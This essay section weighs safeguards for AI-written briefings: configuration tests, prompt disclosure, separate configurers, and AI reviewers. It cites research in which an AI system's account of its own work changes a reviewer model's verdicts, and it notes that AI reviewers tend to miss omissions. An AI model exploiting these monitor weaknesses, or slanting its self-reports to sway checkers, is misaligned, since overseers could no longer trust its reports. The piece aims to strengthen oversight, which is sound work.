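Checking takes much less effort when the checker already knows what the briefing should contain. In a changed-configuration test, someone runs the same record through the system several times, changes one setting and counts how often a particular finding appears.

If six of 20 "constructive" briefings mentioned the ignored cancellations and 16 of 20 neutral ones did, the instruction would almost certainly be responsible, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap. If nine constructive briefings and 12 neutral ones mentioned them, the difference would show very little. A single pair of briefings can't settle the question, since the same settings produce different text each time.

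The board's auditor can also keep the settings fixed and change the record, which is how COVERAGE-TRACE tests a single summary. Suppose the real record shows that the agent ignored 14 cancellations, and the auditor makes one copy that shows none and another that shows 140. If all three produce "Remaining issues are minor and under review," the board has learned that the sentence carries no information about cancellations. This comes close to what Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver needs to know, which is how often the system uses reassuring words for an unsound product.

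Good evidence shows that such tests can detect differences. Cunningham and colleagues found that a staged workflow changed which speakers' arguments appeared in summaries of the same debates, and Carvão and colleagues found that six models scored the same laws differently. The tests are cheap to run, but a skilled person has to choose the findings and interpret the results.

These tests cover only findings that somebody thought of, and comparing models can't reveal an omission that every available model makes. A vendor's update can make last month's results obsolete. A product manager could also misuse the method by generating 40 briefings to find the prompt that makes his system look best, so the board should ask who ran the test and whether it can see all 40.

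### Disclosing prompts, models and sources

With almost no extra work, the system can add a page to the briefing that shows its prompt, the user's request, the model's version and the documents it opened. A product manager is less likely to write "emphasise readiness" if the board will read the instruction. Experiments on persuasion suggest that readers benefit more from learning the writer's aim than from an "AI-generated" label, so the request is probably more useful to the board than the model's name.

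The list of documents is the best protection against defaults that nobody chose. "This briefing used 40 of 3,000 pages" would worry the board member even though she knows nothing about software, but "Be concise and constructive" would probably seem harmless to her. Many directors would skip the extra page, so somebody else should have the job of reading it.

The United States government's rules on AI neutrality address only part of this problem. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show that they are open about such judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance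 on what agencies should obtain from vendors, including documentation of each model and a way for users to report problems.

Under these rules, the agency that buys the model gets information about it, but the official who reads its briefings doesn't. The rules also make an exception for judgments that the user asked for. When a staff member asks for the strongest case for a policy, the staff member is the user, and the minister or board member who receives the answer may never see the request. The order doesn't apply to Congress or to private companies' boards. The government also has an interest in how it defines neutrality, because many briefings are about the government.

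Journalists can sometimes use freedom of information law to see an official's AI exchanges after the event. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used it to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. Among other things, Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized UK businesses were slow to adopt AI. His department released only exchanges from his official work.

The release let outsiders see what a minister had asked and what the chatbot had told him, which nobody can do for a conversation with an adviser. But it didn't reveal the instructions OpenAI had given the model. It also depended on a journalist knowing the records existed, and it came too late to affect any decision Kyle had used the chatbot's answers to make. Ministers who expect publication might ask fewer awkward questions, which is one reason the Congressional Research Service keeps its answers to members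 confidential. An institution could reduce this problem by showing the prompts to an auditor instead of the public.

### Taking the prompt away from the product manager

The person or system that the overseer is judging shouldn't configure the briefing. In the board's case, the product manager would supply the record, and the company secretary or the audit committee would choose the model, write the request and decide which folders the model opens. For the same reason, the pharmacy manager shouldn't rely solely on the ordering agent's account of its own night's work. A second system could prepare her morning report from the action log.

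Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight has to be deliberate, with named people who have explicit duties and training, and that doing it effectively may often require dividing the work. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a clinical safety officer monitors the AI for declining performance, so neither could easily conceal a problem from the other. Official research agencies have a similar protection when Congress, not the president, appoints the people who estimate what the president's policies would cost.

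Having someone other than the product manager configure the briefing removes a motive for slant, but it doesn't improve the configurer's judgment. A company secretary who knows nothing about pharmacy software will probably accept the default template. Its headings are "Benefits", "Costs" and "Timetable", so a briefing that follows it will leave out the ignored cancellations, just as the product manager would have. The product manager still influences what the engineers write down.

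Another safeguard that would take little effort is to let the people who wrote the record read the briefing before the board does. The engineer who wrote page 1,912 would need ten minutes to notice that her finding was missing. She should be able to tell the audit committee directly, because she may work for the product manager.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. No experiment described here compared briefings configured by an interested party with those configured by someone else. The argument relies on the experiments in which opposite instructions produced opposite effects on readers, and on the long experience of institutions that keep auditors separate from the people they audit.

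### When the checker is also an AI

Institutions that can't afford human checkers may have one AI review another's work, often with an account of how the first system reached its answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did not find the effect one might expect, which is that a confident account leads the reviewer to approve mistakes.

The researchers gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant meant to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations were correct and half broke one requirement. When a recommendation was wrong, the reviews the model could consult always included one that revealed the error. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and changed only the assistant's account of its work, which ranged from none to a detailed one in which the assistant claimed to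 have double-checked the requirement the restaurant failed.

The reviewing models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors whatever the account, but more detailed accounts made some of them reject more correct work. When reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, more detailed accounts raised false rejections across all five models from 39 to 60 per cent. The Qwen model's rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent, while the two Claude models' rates changed much less. Adding labels reduced false rejections considerably, but in three models they still rose as the accounts became more detailed.

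How a system describes its work can therefore change a reviewer's verdict on the same evidence. Whoever sets the format of that description has some influence over the reviewer, even without knowing which verdict it will favor. By the researchers' figures, a detailed account is worth including only if missing an error is about 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work. Rejected work usually goes back to a person, which uses up the time the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

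Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the account before the reviewer sees it. Their figures support this. With unlabelled reviews, the models rejected 50 per cent of correct work after a short account, which was less than after a detailed account but more than with none. They also suggest, but didn't test, having different models check the account and the answer. Their result doesn't rule out that AI reviewers can be fooled, because the reviewers always had the evidence of each error. A reviewer given both the briefing and the engineer's note would probably notice the contradiction, but it couldn't do so if it received the briefing and a confident account without page 1,912.

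AI reviewers are particularly weak at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI reviewers of clinical notes were worse at finding omissions than factual errors, whereas doctors in a study it cites were about equally bad at both. The paper tested five kinds of remedy, including changing the reviewer's instructions and taking several votes, but none made detection of omissions good enough to use. Yang and colleagues had more success with detailed instructions, but their AI reviewer was looking for unfaithful claims that appeared in agents' reports, not for missing information.

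The table gives a rough judgment of how well each safeguard deals with factual errors, deliberate slant and omissions caused by defaults that nobody chose.

| Safeguard | Factual error | Deliberate slant | Unchosen default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing briefers | Good if the rival can quote the record | Good if the two sides have different configurers | Weak if both use similar models or the same documents |
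| Links to evidence | Good for readers who follow them | Weak, because a slanted briefing can cite true passages | Weak, because an omitted finding has no link |
| Random checks against the record | Good for errors that recur | Good if nobody can predict the sample and the checker is an expert | Good for regular omissions, poor for a single buried page |
| Changed-configuration tests | Some help, when versions contradict each other | Good for slant that comes from instructions | Good for a setting that someone varies, poor for habits all models share |
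| Disclosure of prompts, models and sources | Little help | Good against instructions that would embarrass their author | Good for showing unread documents, poor for effects of training |
| Separate configurer | Little help | Good against the person with a stake in the decision | Little help, unless the new configurer questions the defaults |
| AI reviewer | Good if it can see the evidence | Weak when every statement is true | Weak, because it tends to miss omissions |
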